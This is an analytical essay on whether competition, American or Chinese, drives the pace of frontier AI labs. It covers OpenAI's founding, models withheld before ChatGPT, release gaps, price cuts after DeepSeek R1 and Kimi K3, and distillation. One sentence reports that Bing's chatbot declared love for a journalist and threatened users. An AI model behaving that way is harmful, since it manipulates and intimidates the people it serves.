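Google's purchase of DeepMind created the first rivalry. In a May 2015 email published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman and Musk founded OpenAI that December. Altman had planned to raise $100 million, according to Fortune (2024), but Musk wanted to announce $1 billion to avoid looking "hopeless" next to Google's and Facebook's spending.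 Musk later told OpenAI that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

The founders also planned to be cautious. In an email that OpenAI has published, Altman proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. The founders wanted to be both faster and more careful than Google. People often make the same safest-builder argument today, with China as the rival.

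Microsoft joined in for similar reasons. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates about the work of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain. Quartz reports that Scott had at first dismissed this work, but became "very, very worried" when he compared Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's. *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), a court exhibit, shows that Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief, Amy Hood, adding that it explained "why I want us to do this". Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI the following month.

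This email is public because of the government's antitrust case against Google, so it was bound to be about Google, and much of it is blacked out. Microsoft's executives may have discussed China in other messages that weren't needed for the case. The OpenAI emails are better evidence on this point because Musk's lawsuit was about OpenAI's purpose, yet the competitor its founders worried about was still Google.

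### Models that stayed in the lab

Although they were already competing, US labs held back several of their best models between 2019 and 2022, some for months and others permanently.

| Model | Developer | Ready or announced | Open to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | OpenAI | February 2019 | November 2019 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | Waiting list until November 2021 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | Never |
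| LaMDA | Google | May 2021 | March 2023, in a smaller version |
| Claude | Anthropic | Spring 2022 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | August 2022 | March 2023 |

OpenAI thought people might use GPT-2 to produce fake news and spam, so in 2019 it published a small version first, then larger ones in May and August. It released the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent graduates of Brown University had made their own copy. With GPT-3, OpenAI kept the model on its own computers and charged approved customers to use it, which made it easier to cut off abusers and brought in revenue.

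DeepMind trained Gopher, which was larger than GPT-3, in late 2020 and did not announce it for a year. Google's reasons for keeping LaMDA in-house were more commercial. At a staff meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether the company was losing its advantage to less cautious start-ups. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, who ran its AI division, replied that mistakes would damage Google's reputation more than a small company's, Gizmodo reported. A recent example was Galactica, a model for scientists that Meta put online two weeks before ChatGPT appeared and took down after three days because it invented facts.

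Google also earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to look at the ads. Arrow's replacement effect, in which a company gains less from a new product that displaces its existing sales, would make Google slow to release a chatbot. Two of the engineers behind LaMDA, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, grew tired of waiting and left in 2021 to start their own chatbot company.

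Anthropic is the only one of these companies that held a model back expressly to avoid speeding up the field. According to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It also generally did not publish its capabilities research. It began to offer Claude to customers once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had been narrowed by OpenAI. So Anthropic held Claude back while it was ahead, and released it when waiting no longer kept anything new off the market.

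This is Anthropic's own account, and the company was only about a year old when it made the choice. But it gave up a chance to release a chatbot months before ChatGPT. In the same document, it also argued that too much caution would leave safety researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

### Training kept accelerating

While the labs held back products, they kept increasing the computation they used for training. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much computation it took to train each of 123 important AI systems. That amount doubled about every 20 months before 2010, roughly in line with improvements in chips, and about every six months after that. From late 2015, starting with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, large companies trained a few models with 10 to 100 times more computation than the rest.

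Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the ten largest models at any time grew even faster, at 6.9-fold a year from 2010 to June 2020, slowing to about 4-fold from around 2018. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, or 67 times as many, and OpenAI finished training GPT-4 before ChatGPT existed. Most of this growth came from higher spending, since chips improved more slowly. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate that the cost of training the largest models has risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, doubling about every nine and a half months.

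Ding and Xiao date China's first large pre-trained model to December 2020, so most of this growth came before US labs had a Chinese competitor to fear. Growth did not speed up afterward. Epoch AI puts it at 5-fold a year for frontier language models since 2020, a period that includes the alarm about DeepSeek. The comparison is rough, because early models were so small that researchers could multiply their size cheaply, and Epoch AI thinks this may be why growth slowed. Chinese competition could have kept growth from slowing further, but labs in 2019 already wanted models several times larger each year without it.

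### Two weeks to release a chatbot

In mid-November 2022, OpenAI's staff were preparing to release GPT-4 early the next year when an executive gave them two weeks to put out a free chatbot based on an older model. According to an article in Khaleej Times, some of OpenAI's leaders feared other companies would release chatbots first, and hoped that users' feedback would improve GPT-4. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel later reported in *The Atlantic* that staff had heard rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic. If so, Anthropic's decision not to release Claude did not prevent the race it was meant to avoid, because OpenAI could not tell that Anthropic was holding back.

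Other accounts give less weight to fear. Forbes, which Willison (2025) quotes, reported that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn in favour of more specialised tools, then revived it when those failed to catch on with its own staff and image generators such as Stable Diffusion were exciting everyone else. The executives spent a whole meeting on whether to release it, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told CNBC, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch, Dev Day*. These accounts are compatible, and in none of them did a Chinese company prompt the decision. (Stability AI, which released Stable Diffusion, was British.)

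A former OpenAI board member later said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, Xataka On reports. This does not necessarily break the promise in Altman's 2015 email, because OpenAI already sold access to similar models and few people would have said that a chatbot endangered humanity. Still, the founders had planned in 2015 for the board to approve risky releases, and seven years later nobody asked the board about the company's most important release.

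Google changed course within weeks. Pichai declared a "code red", an internal emergency, in the same month that he and Dean defended their caution to staff. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) describes Google massively expanding its efforts out of fear for its search business. Managers told the LaMDA team to put a rival to ChatGPT ahead of its other work, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, came back to review the AI strategy. In January *The New York Times* reported on an internal presentation in which Google said it would "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in releasing AI.

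On 6 February 2023 Google announced its chatbot, Bard, which ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. The next day Microsoft launched a version of its Bing search engine that used an OpenAI model, and Nadella told the audience, "The race starts today." An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bing's chatbot declared its love for a journalist and threatened other users, so ten days after the launch Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each. In early March Google's staff were still asking what Bard was for, and its product lead assured them that it was "not search" (Mollman, 2023, *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*).

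Baidu, China's best-known AI company, confirmed on the day of the Bing launch that it was also building a chatbot, and showed Ernie Bot to the public in March. It was following US companies, as it had with GPT-3.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, roughly when it had planned to, after about seven months of testing and adjustment. The companies rushed only chatbots built on models they already had, and these were weak enough that their mistakes embarrassed the companies without doing much harm.

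### Whether there was anything to race for

Labs may have been careful before ChatGPT because there was little to race for, not because they had few rivals, so removing some rivals might not bring the care back. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Forbes that none of them had been "that enamored" of the chatbot, and its popularity surprised Hassabis too. A company that holds back a product it thinks few people want gives up little. In the contest model, each firm's spending rises in proportion to the prize, so if ChatGPT made the prize look ten times larger, the same firms would spend ten times as much.

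The objection that labs expected little reward is right about products but weaker about research. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, and training costs were more than doubling every year, so at least some people expected a large reward. Anthropic's founders held Claude back although they already thought AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution. Low expectations also do not explain well why OpenAI initially withheld the full GPT-2 model, because it was worried about harm and had no product in mind.

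The number of rivals does not explain the change well. By the autumn of 2022, OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had all trained large language models, about as many American developers as lead the field now. No important competitor appeared between October 2022 and February 2023. Instead, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which attracted a million users in five days, and Google abandoned a policy that it had defended to its staff earlier the same month. American labs would still know how many people will pay for AI if the Chinese labs closed.

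## How new American entrants changed the pace

After ChatGPT showed how many people would pay for AI, several more American companies set out to build frontier models. If new domestic rivals make all labs move faster, the effect should be visible in the years since 2023. Those years also offer some evidence on whether another American company would replace a Chinese lab that disappeared.

### The newcomers

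Anthropic, the earlier entrant, became a leader. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, and in 2024 its Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead on Epoch AI's capabilities index. By spring 2026, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from business customers, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026).

| Entrant | Started | Money | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, now SpaceX's AI unit | 2023 | Raised $20 billion in January 2026 alone | Near the frontier in July, but behind by Musk's own account |
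| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | About $7 billion, plus a reported $5 billion from Nvidia | No product by late August |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | Raised $2 billion in October 2025 | Had no frontier model when it raised the money |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | Raised $2 billion in July 2025 and sought $5–6 billion more in September 2026 | Open-weight models below the frontier |
| Meta's superintelligence lab | June 2025 | Meta's own profits | Muse Spark models a few months behind the leaders, and a personal agent called Muse |
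| Microsoft's own models | August 2025 | Microsoft's own profits | Small, cheap models |
| Amazon's Ergo | December 2026 | Amazon's own profits | Open-weight model below the frontier |

Former OpenAI leaders founded most of the start-ups. Musk co-founded OpenAI before starting xAI, Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist before starting Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati was its chief technology officer before starting Thinking Machines. Microsoft's entry also depended on OpenAI, because their contract had barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own until October 2025.

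Reflection AI, founded by two former DeepMind researchers, is the exception. It raised $2 billion by presenting itself as America's open answer to DeepSeek. Amazon has pitched Ergo in a similar way. Without Chinese labs, the purpose of both Reflection and Ergo would have been harder to explain.

Safe Superintelligence is the hardest lab to describe as racing. It has no revenue and does not plan to sell anything soon, and LinkedIn listed only 33 people as working there in July 2026, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026), a Chinese news report. It has no customers, so it isn't taking any from OpenAI. But Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) reports that it wants ten times as much computing power within a year, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested in August that a first product might be close.

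### Bidding for researchers

In June 2025, two months after its Llama 4 model disappointed users, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. It put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence lab and began hiring from rival labs. Altman said Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and OpenAI told its researchers it was revising their pay. Meta also hired Daniel Gross, who had co-founded Safe Superintelligence a year earlier.

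Competition has continued without Meta at its centre. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) reports that in one week of June 2026, Noam Shazeer joined OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Two years earlier, Google had brought Shazeer back from his chatbot start-up in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion.

Bidding for researchers may not speed up the field. A researcher who moves from Google to Anthropic helps one lab and hurts the other, and both lose some weeks to the move. The stronger effect is probably that researchers take what they know with them, which keeps the labs close together. In Harris and Vickers's model of an uncertain race, rivals work hardest when they are close. Chinese labs compete for few of these researchers, so the bidding would hardly change if those labs disappeared.

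### Building at speed

xAI built its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, according to IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *New York Times* report. Part of the speed came from running gas turbines on the site before it had air-pollution permits for them, which xAI argued it didn't need for temporary equipment.

Colossus worried OpenAI. According to press reports in September 2024, Altman told Microsoft executives that xAI might soon have access to more computing power. This is the best evidence that an American newcomer made an American leader feel rushed, and the concern was not about China. But OpenAI was already planning giant data centres, and the press had reported on its Stargate project months before Colossus opened. At most, xAI could have brought those plans forward.

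### Shorter gaps between releases

In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted 67 flagship models that seven labs released between March 2023 and mid-July 2026. Five of the labs are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) and two are Chinese (DeepSeek and Moonshot).

| Year | Releases, all seven labs | Average gap, all seven | Average gap, OpenAI | Average gap, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
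| 2023 (from March) | 8 | 38 days | – | – |
| 2024 | 12 | 29 days | 103 days | 116 days |
| 2025 | 24 | 14 days | 52 days | 55 days |
| 2026 (to 16 July) | 23 | 8 days | 35 days | 29 days |

Segreto thinks the industry's gap between releases has shrunk largely because more labs have joined. That explains why the combined gap is so short, but not much of its fall since 2024. Going by their average gaps, OpenAI and Anthropic made a little over half of the releases in both 2024 and 2026, so together they sped up about as much as the whole group.

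New entrants could still have caused the faster turnover at the top, if OpenAI and Anthropic were responding to them, but the timing gives this little support. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days, and xAI was founded and released its first model during that time without shortening the lead. Epoch AI finds that 17 models have led the index since then, for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests either that GPT-4 was unusually good for its time or that competition has become much fiercer.

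Epoch AI's dates also show that a new leading model isn't always a new competitive threat. Three of the five longest leads since GPT-4's ended when one OpenAI model replaced another, with o1 replacing o1-mini, GPT-5 replacing o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro replacing GPT-5. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a new leader, and GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by half a point.

Much else changed in the same years. Epoch AI estimates that its index began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024, and connects this with reasoning models and reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good answers. Labs also stopped saving improvements for a yearly flagship and began to release them in small steps, which Segreto points out they can only start doing once. That may be why more releases have not meant more records. In Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every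 4* (2026), the average gap between record-setting models fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026. (Keenable compiled this from other people's trackers, so the figures are rough.)

SwiftAlerts gives another explanation, from Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton. Anthropic's engineers use Claude to help build the next Claude, and OpenAI's do the same with Codex. If this makes each new model faster to build, the labs with the best coding tools should get further ahead of the others. Excluding minor versions, SwiftAlerts found that Anthropic had roughly tripled its yearly rate of releases and OpenAI had more than doubled its rate, while Google's stayed flat until it jumped in spring 2026 and DeepSeek's stayed steady. All four faced the same new American rivals. If those rivals were the main cause, Google should have sped up sooner, since it had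 as much to lose as OpenAI. SwiftAlerts cautions that more money or better management would produce the same pattern as AI-assisted research. Neither its count nor Segreto's includes Meta's Muse Spark, which Epoch AI dates to April 2026.

### Prices and free models

Entrants have had a clearer effect on prices. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that the number of labs scoring above 50 on its own index rose from two to six between early June and mid-July 2026. The four additions were two American labs, SpaceX and Meta, and two Chinese labs, Moonshot and Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had been the cheapest model at its level, at 32 cents for an average test task. Within weeks, two American labs offered the same score for less, with Meta, an entrant, at 26 cents and OpenAI, a leader, at 21 cents.

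Cheap models that are nearly as good as the best one make first place more valuable, at least for a few weeks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the index by one point and cost $2.75 a task, compared with $1.04 for the model in second place. A lab that loses first place can soon no longer charge such a premium, so price cuts by followers give the leaders a reason to release their next model quickly.

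Thinking Machines has gone after a different market. It published the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026 and admits that the model isn't the best available (Constantin, 2026, *Thinking Machines Inkling*). It wants companies to adapt the model to their own work. Microsoft's coding model is also meant to be cheap. According to the investor Tunguz (2026), it matches one of Anthropic's smaller models on a programming test while using 60% fewer tokens, the units of text that customers pay for. Neither company puts much pressure on a leading lab that is deciding whether to test for another month.

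### Looser safety practice

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, which researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised in public, and published one the next month. That summer the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, graded labs on safety and gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and both xAI and Meta a D.

A new lab with weak safeguards can lead others to weaken theirs. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety rules that lets it relax its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause applies to rivals in any country and has conditions, including that OpenAI publicly disclose the change. Removing the Chinese labs would remove some of the most likely triggers, since the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek and Z.ai an F for safety, but xAI would remain a possible trigger.

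### When xAI fell behind

xAI also provides something rarer, a competitor that caught up and then slipped. Artificial Analysis' *Q3 2025 State of AI Highlights Report* (2025) has it joining OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at the top of the index. In March 2026 it was still second in Arena's user votes, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But a month later Epoch AI scored Grok 4.3 Beta at 149, a point below GPT-5, which was eight months old, and two points below a Chinese model from the same week. (Those differences are within the margin of error, though the gap of nine points to the best American model is not.) Grok 4.5 recovered some of the ground in July. In August Musk told the staff of Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*.

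OpenAI and Anthropic had their shortest gaps between releases in the first half of 2026, when Grok was at its weakest. OpenAI was still releasing models often in the autumn. LMMarketCap's *Model Release Velocity*, which includes small models, shows that 20 of OpenAI's 100 models came out in the 90 days to November. This counts against the view that American labs relax when one of several rivals fades. But it is a single case, and xAI had only fallen behind, so the leaders could reasonably have worried that it would recover.

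The slip also strengthened two other labs, Anthropic and Google. Since May 2026 SpaceX has rented out computing power that its own researchers were not using well enough, and in August Musk briefly renamed a staff group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". IT之家 reports that Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX run to 2029 and are worth up to $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the computing power. Google will pay $920 million a month to use about 110,000 Nvidia chips. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk has sidelined some of SpaceX's own projects, such as the image generator Grok Imagine.

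In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, such a transfer of resources brings AGI sooner. A Chinese lab that vanished would pass on much less, because its Huawei chips would stay in China. But the data centres in Southeast Asia that rent Nvidia chips to Chinese companies would need new customers, and American labs are short of computing power.

### Would another American company take China's place?

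Economists usually expect new firms to fill a profitable gap in a market. In the contest arithmetic used earlier, five equal firms each expect a profit of 0.04V, where V is the prize. If the Chinese firm leaves, a newcomer taking its place expects the same profit, so it will enter if reaching the frontier costs less than 0.04V, or $40 billion for a $1 trillion prize. With five firms competing again, the race is as fast as before.

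The counterargument is that few companies can now afford to reach the frontier. The $7 billion that Safe Superintelligence had raised by the summer of 2026 would pay for a little over two months of what Anthropic will owe SpaceX. Thinking Machines had no model near the frontier when it was in talks to raise money at a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. Of the entrants since 2023, only xAI and Meta have reached Artificial Analysis' leading group, and each had one of the world's richest men behind it. Entry also takes years. Anthropic needed three years to reach the top, and xAI needed about two.

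High costs don't keep out Amazon or Microsoft, which can pay from their own profits. Start-ups can get funding from Nvidia, which gains from having more customers for its chips. Nvidia would supply about half of the new money for Thinking Machines, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*.

A company could replace the Chinese labs as a competitor without reaching the frontier, though both sides of this argument assume otherwise. Chinese labs themselves trail the frontier by months, and so do some American companies. On Epoch AI's index, Meta's Muse Spark was about four months behind the American frontier when it came out in April 2026, and Grok 4.3 Beta was at least eight months behind. The leaders would still have competitors close behind them if the Chinese labs closed.

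American companies are less ready to replace the free Chinese models. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Without the Chinese models, customers who wanted a cheap alternative would have to use American ones like Inkling or Ergo until those improved. In the meantime, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could charge more, which would give them a reason to go faster.

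## How US labs responded to Chinese and to American releases

Chinese labs have twice startled their American competitors, with DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. American labs have startled one another at least as often. If Chinese competition matters most, US labs should have reacted more strongly to those two models than to comparable American ones, by bringing releases forward, cutting prices, spending more or moving staff.

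### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and a week later its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store. Technology shares fell because DeepSeek said it had used only a fraction of the chips American labs rely on. That night Altman called R1 impressive and added, "we will pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*.

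It is hard to find a release that Altman did move forward. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but Altman had written on 17 January, three days before R1, that it would arrive in about two weeks. OpenAI had also announced the stronger o3 in December. Goldstein and Salib (2025) cite o3 in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* as evidence that the best Chinese model was still a generation behind. R1's influence is easier to see in OpenAI's prices and free access. It charged $4.40 per million output tokens for o3-mini, compared with $12 for o1-mini, and o3-mini was its first reasoning model available to free users.

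Altman also said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open-source models and would "maintain less of a lead" than before, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). OpenAI published two open-weight models that August.

Some investors concluded from R1 that American companies would need fewer chips. Altman disagreed, writing that "more compute is more important now than ever before", according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). Within two weeks Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet had outlined plans to spend up to $320 billion in 2025, compared with $230 billion in 2024, according to GDN Online's *Tech megacaps plan to spend more than $300bn in 2025*. That was a planned rise of 39%, after a 63% rise in 2024, before R1 existed, according to The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up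 over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025). The companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, so R1 didn't make them cut back, but their first plans after it don't show a sudden acceleration either.

### Gemini 3 and the "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, as Google had done three years earlier in response to ChatGPT. In a memo, he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay work on advertising and AI agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Gemini had reached 650 million monthly users in October, and OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion, according to Goldman's *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (2025).

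OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The Verge had reported that pressure from competitors led OpenAI to move the launch forward from later in the month, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is racing to give ChatGPT a flashy upgrade*. But Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its date, according to Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*. Customers had been trying out the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished it before the memo. GPT-5.2 took many months to build, so OpenAI could not have built it in response to Gemini 3. At most, OpenAI responded to Gemini 3 by cutting a week or two of further testing and preparation.

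OpenAI did not compete on price this time. GPT-5.2 cost $14 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for GPT-5.1.

Altman later told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that code reds were "relatively low stakes" and that OpenAI had declared one over DeepSeek too (Kantrowitz, *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*). He expected one or two a year and said they had usually lasted six or eight weeks (Okemwa, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI has declared 'code red' multiple times this year*). At that rate, OpenAI would spend between six and sixteen weeks of every year under a code red. One of the two code reds that Altman described in 2025 was a response to a Chinese company, and the other to an American one. But a code red mostly moves people from one project to another. In December OpenAI sped up work on ChatGPT by slowing work on its agents, so the code red is weak evidence that the whole company went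 faster.

### The summer of 2026

The clearest American case of 2026 began in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. On 10 June *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was considering drastic price cuts, according to DoremonAI's *The Great AI Token War* (2026). *OpenAI mulls slashing prices as it competes with Anthropic for users*, a post by agentifysh, linked the possible cuts to that competition. By mid-July OpenAI had temporarily lifted its five-hour limits for subscribers, and Anthropic had raised the weekly limit on its coding tool by 50%, according to 新智元's *Kimi逼得两大巨头改变定价？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Altman publicly admitted that OpenAI had not done well over the previous twelve months and said this was mostly his own fault.

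On 16 July, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, promising performance close to Fable 5's for $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5. Gordon (2026) reports in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that many observers, including Amodei, had not expected a Chinese lab to get so close for another six months. Shares in the chipmaker TSMC fell by 7% the day after the announcement, although it had just reported a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit.

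Two weeks later OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80%. It also cut the price of the mid-range Terra by 20% to $12, less than K3. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* attributes the cuts to competition from Chinese models and notes that OpenAI kept its strongest model, Sol, at $30. Anthropic did not lower its prices but launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026).

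The labs had reason to worry about losing customers. In one week of July, Chinese models processed 57% of the tokens that US firms used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to The Next Web. In a survey of 260 decision-makers at large American companies, 47% said their firm used a Chinese model.

But OpenAI had been considering price cuts for five weeks before K3 came out, with Anthropic in mind. Digital Citizen reports that OpenAI also credited the Luna cut to a more efficient design. K3 probably affected the size and timing of a cut that was already likely.

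Spending plans rose again within a few weeks of K3's release. Alphabet raised its plan for 2026 to between $195 billion and $205 billion, and Amazon raised its plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, according to EMARKETER's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*. Amazon attributed its increase to higher memory chip prices, so the extra money may not buy much more computing power. Microsoft left its plan unchanged and Meta raised only the lower end of its range, according to UBS's *Tech earnings point to a broader AI trade*.

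### Where the responses differed

| Rival's release | Release dates | Prices | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Altman promised to bring some forward | o3-mini 63% cheaper than o1-mini | Code red |
| Google Gemini 3, November 2025 | OpenAI reportedly moved GPT-5.2 forward | GPT-5.2 40% dearer than GPT-5.1 | Code red |
| Anthropic Fable 5, June 2026 | – | OpenAI considered deep cuts and loosened usage limits | – |
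| Moonshot Kimi K3, July 2026 | – | OpenAI cut Luna by 80% and Terra by 20% | – |

A dash means there is no clear evidence either way. OpenAI responded to DeepSeek and Google in the same way on staffing and release dates. It cut prices more after the Chinese releases, as one would expect when the new rival is cheap and anyone can download its model. Losing the Chinese labs would therefore raise US labs' profit margins more than it would slow their releases.

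Higher margins might even speed the labs up. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the open release of K3 "decelerationist", according to Sina's *OpenAI战略主管Dean W. Ball称Kimi开源是减速主义，为何2.8万亿参数模型引发AI路线之争？* (2026). OpenAI loses money to free models, so Ball has an interest in saying they slow AI down.

Chinese and American releases differed more in their political effects than in their effects on the labs' business. President Trump called R1 a "wakeup call" for American industry. After K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) warned that tougher safety rules could slow US labs just as China was accelerating. Gemini 3 alarmed OpenAI, but it gave nobody a national-security reason to oppose a safety law. Chinese releases therefore seem to be a bigger obstacle to labs slowing down by agreement than to labs slowing down of their own accord.

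We can't conclude much from four cases, particularly as they all rely on timing. By Segreto's count, the seven leading labs together released a flagship model about every eight days in the first half of 2026. If they had picked their dates at random, at least one would still have released a flagship within ten days of K3 about 70% of the time. DeepSeek released V3.2 on the same day as Altman's memo about Google. Labs also begin work on models many months before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic were already developing GPT-6 and Opus 5 when K3 came out. In the weeks after a rival's release, a lab can change its prices and the date of a nearly finished model. These changes can shorten testing, but they are weak evidence of how fast the lab would be improving its models a year later.

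### Whether an American slowdown would slow China

K3 was also a test of how much Chinese labs rely on American ones. Distilling a model takes a large number of its answers, and Anthropic doesn't sell to Chinese companies, so a Chinese lab that wants to distill Anthropic's models has to disguise its accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot of using thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to the software vendor Miraflow. Axios reports that Anthropic attributes millions of exchanges to Moonshot and other Chinese labs.

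Ten million exchanges of 2,000 tokens each would come to 20 billion tokens, only about 0.13% of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot trained its earlier K2 model. But this comparison understates the value of distillation, because labs use such answers late in training, when a model has already learned from trillions of words and needs good examples of how to work through a task.

Some of the evidence that Chinese labs depend on distillation comes from China. Anthropic cites an article in a state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" they rely on, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut that saves labs from building their own data pipelines.

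On the other side, Goldstein and Salib noted that OpenAI published no evidence when it accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, and both OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse. K3 appeared about a month after Fable 5, and American officials had interrupted some foreign users' access to Fable 5 for part of that time. Moonshot can't have had long to train on Fable 5's answers, yet K3 came close to matching it. Some copying also goes the other way, as when the American company Cursor built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

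mtslive's *America First* argues that if Chinese progress does follow American progress, the US might be able to slow AI down everywhere without a treaty. The essay concedes that Chinese labs have invented techniques that American labs now use, and calls its own argument speculation. It proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models, which nobody has done.

While a lab holds back a finished model for testing, nobody outside the lab can distil it. Delaying a release should therefore shrink America's technical lead by less than the length of the delay, provided the lab's research continues. The delay could still hurt the lab's sales. If Anthropic had held Fable 5 back from June until October, Moonshot's K3 would have ranked above Anthropic's best public model, Opus 4.8, in Arena's text votes from mid-July, and cost 40% less. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also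 on sale by then, and OpenAI reported that it beat Fable 5 on one long engineering test. Anthropic would have risked losing customers that summer even if Moonshot had not existed.

### What export controls have done

Export controls reduce foreign competition by keeping Chinese labs short of computing power. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because it ran out of capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

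The controls have not opened a wide gap between the models, though. In October 2026 Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Anthropic blames distillation and evasion of the controls, and cites federal charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others over the diversion of $2.5 billion of servers to China. It thinks Chinese labs would have drawn level or gone ahead without the controls. That is plausible given their shortage of chips, but it is another counterfactual that nobody can check.

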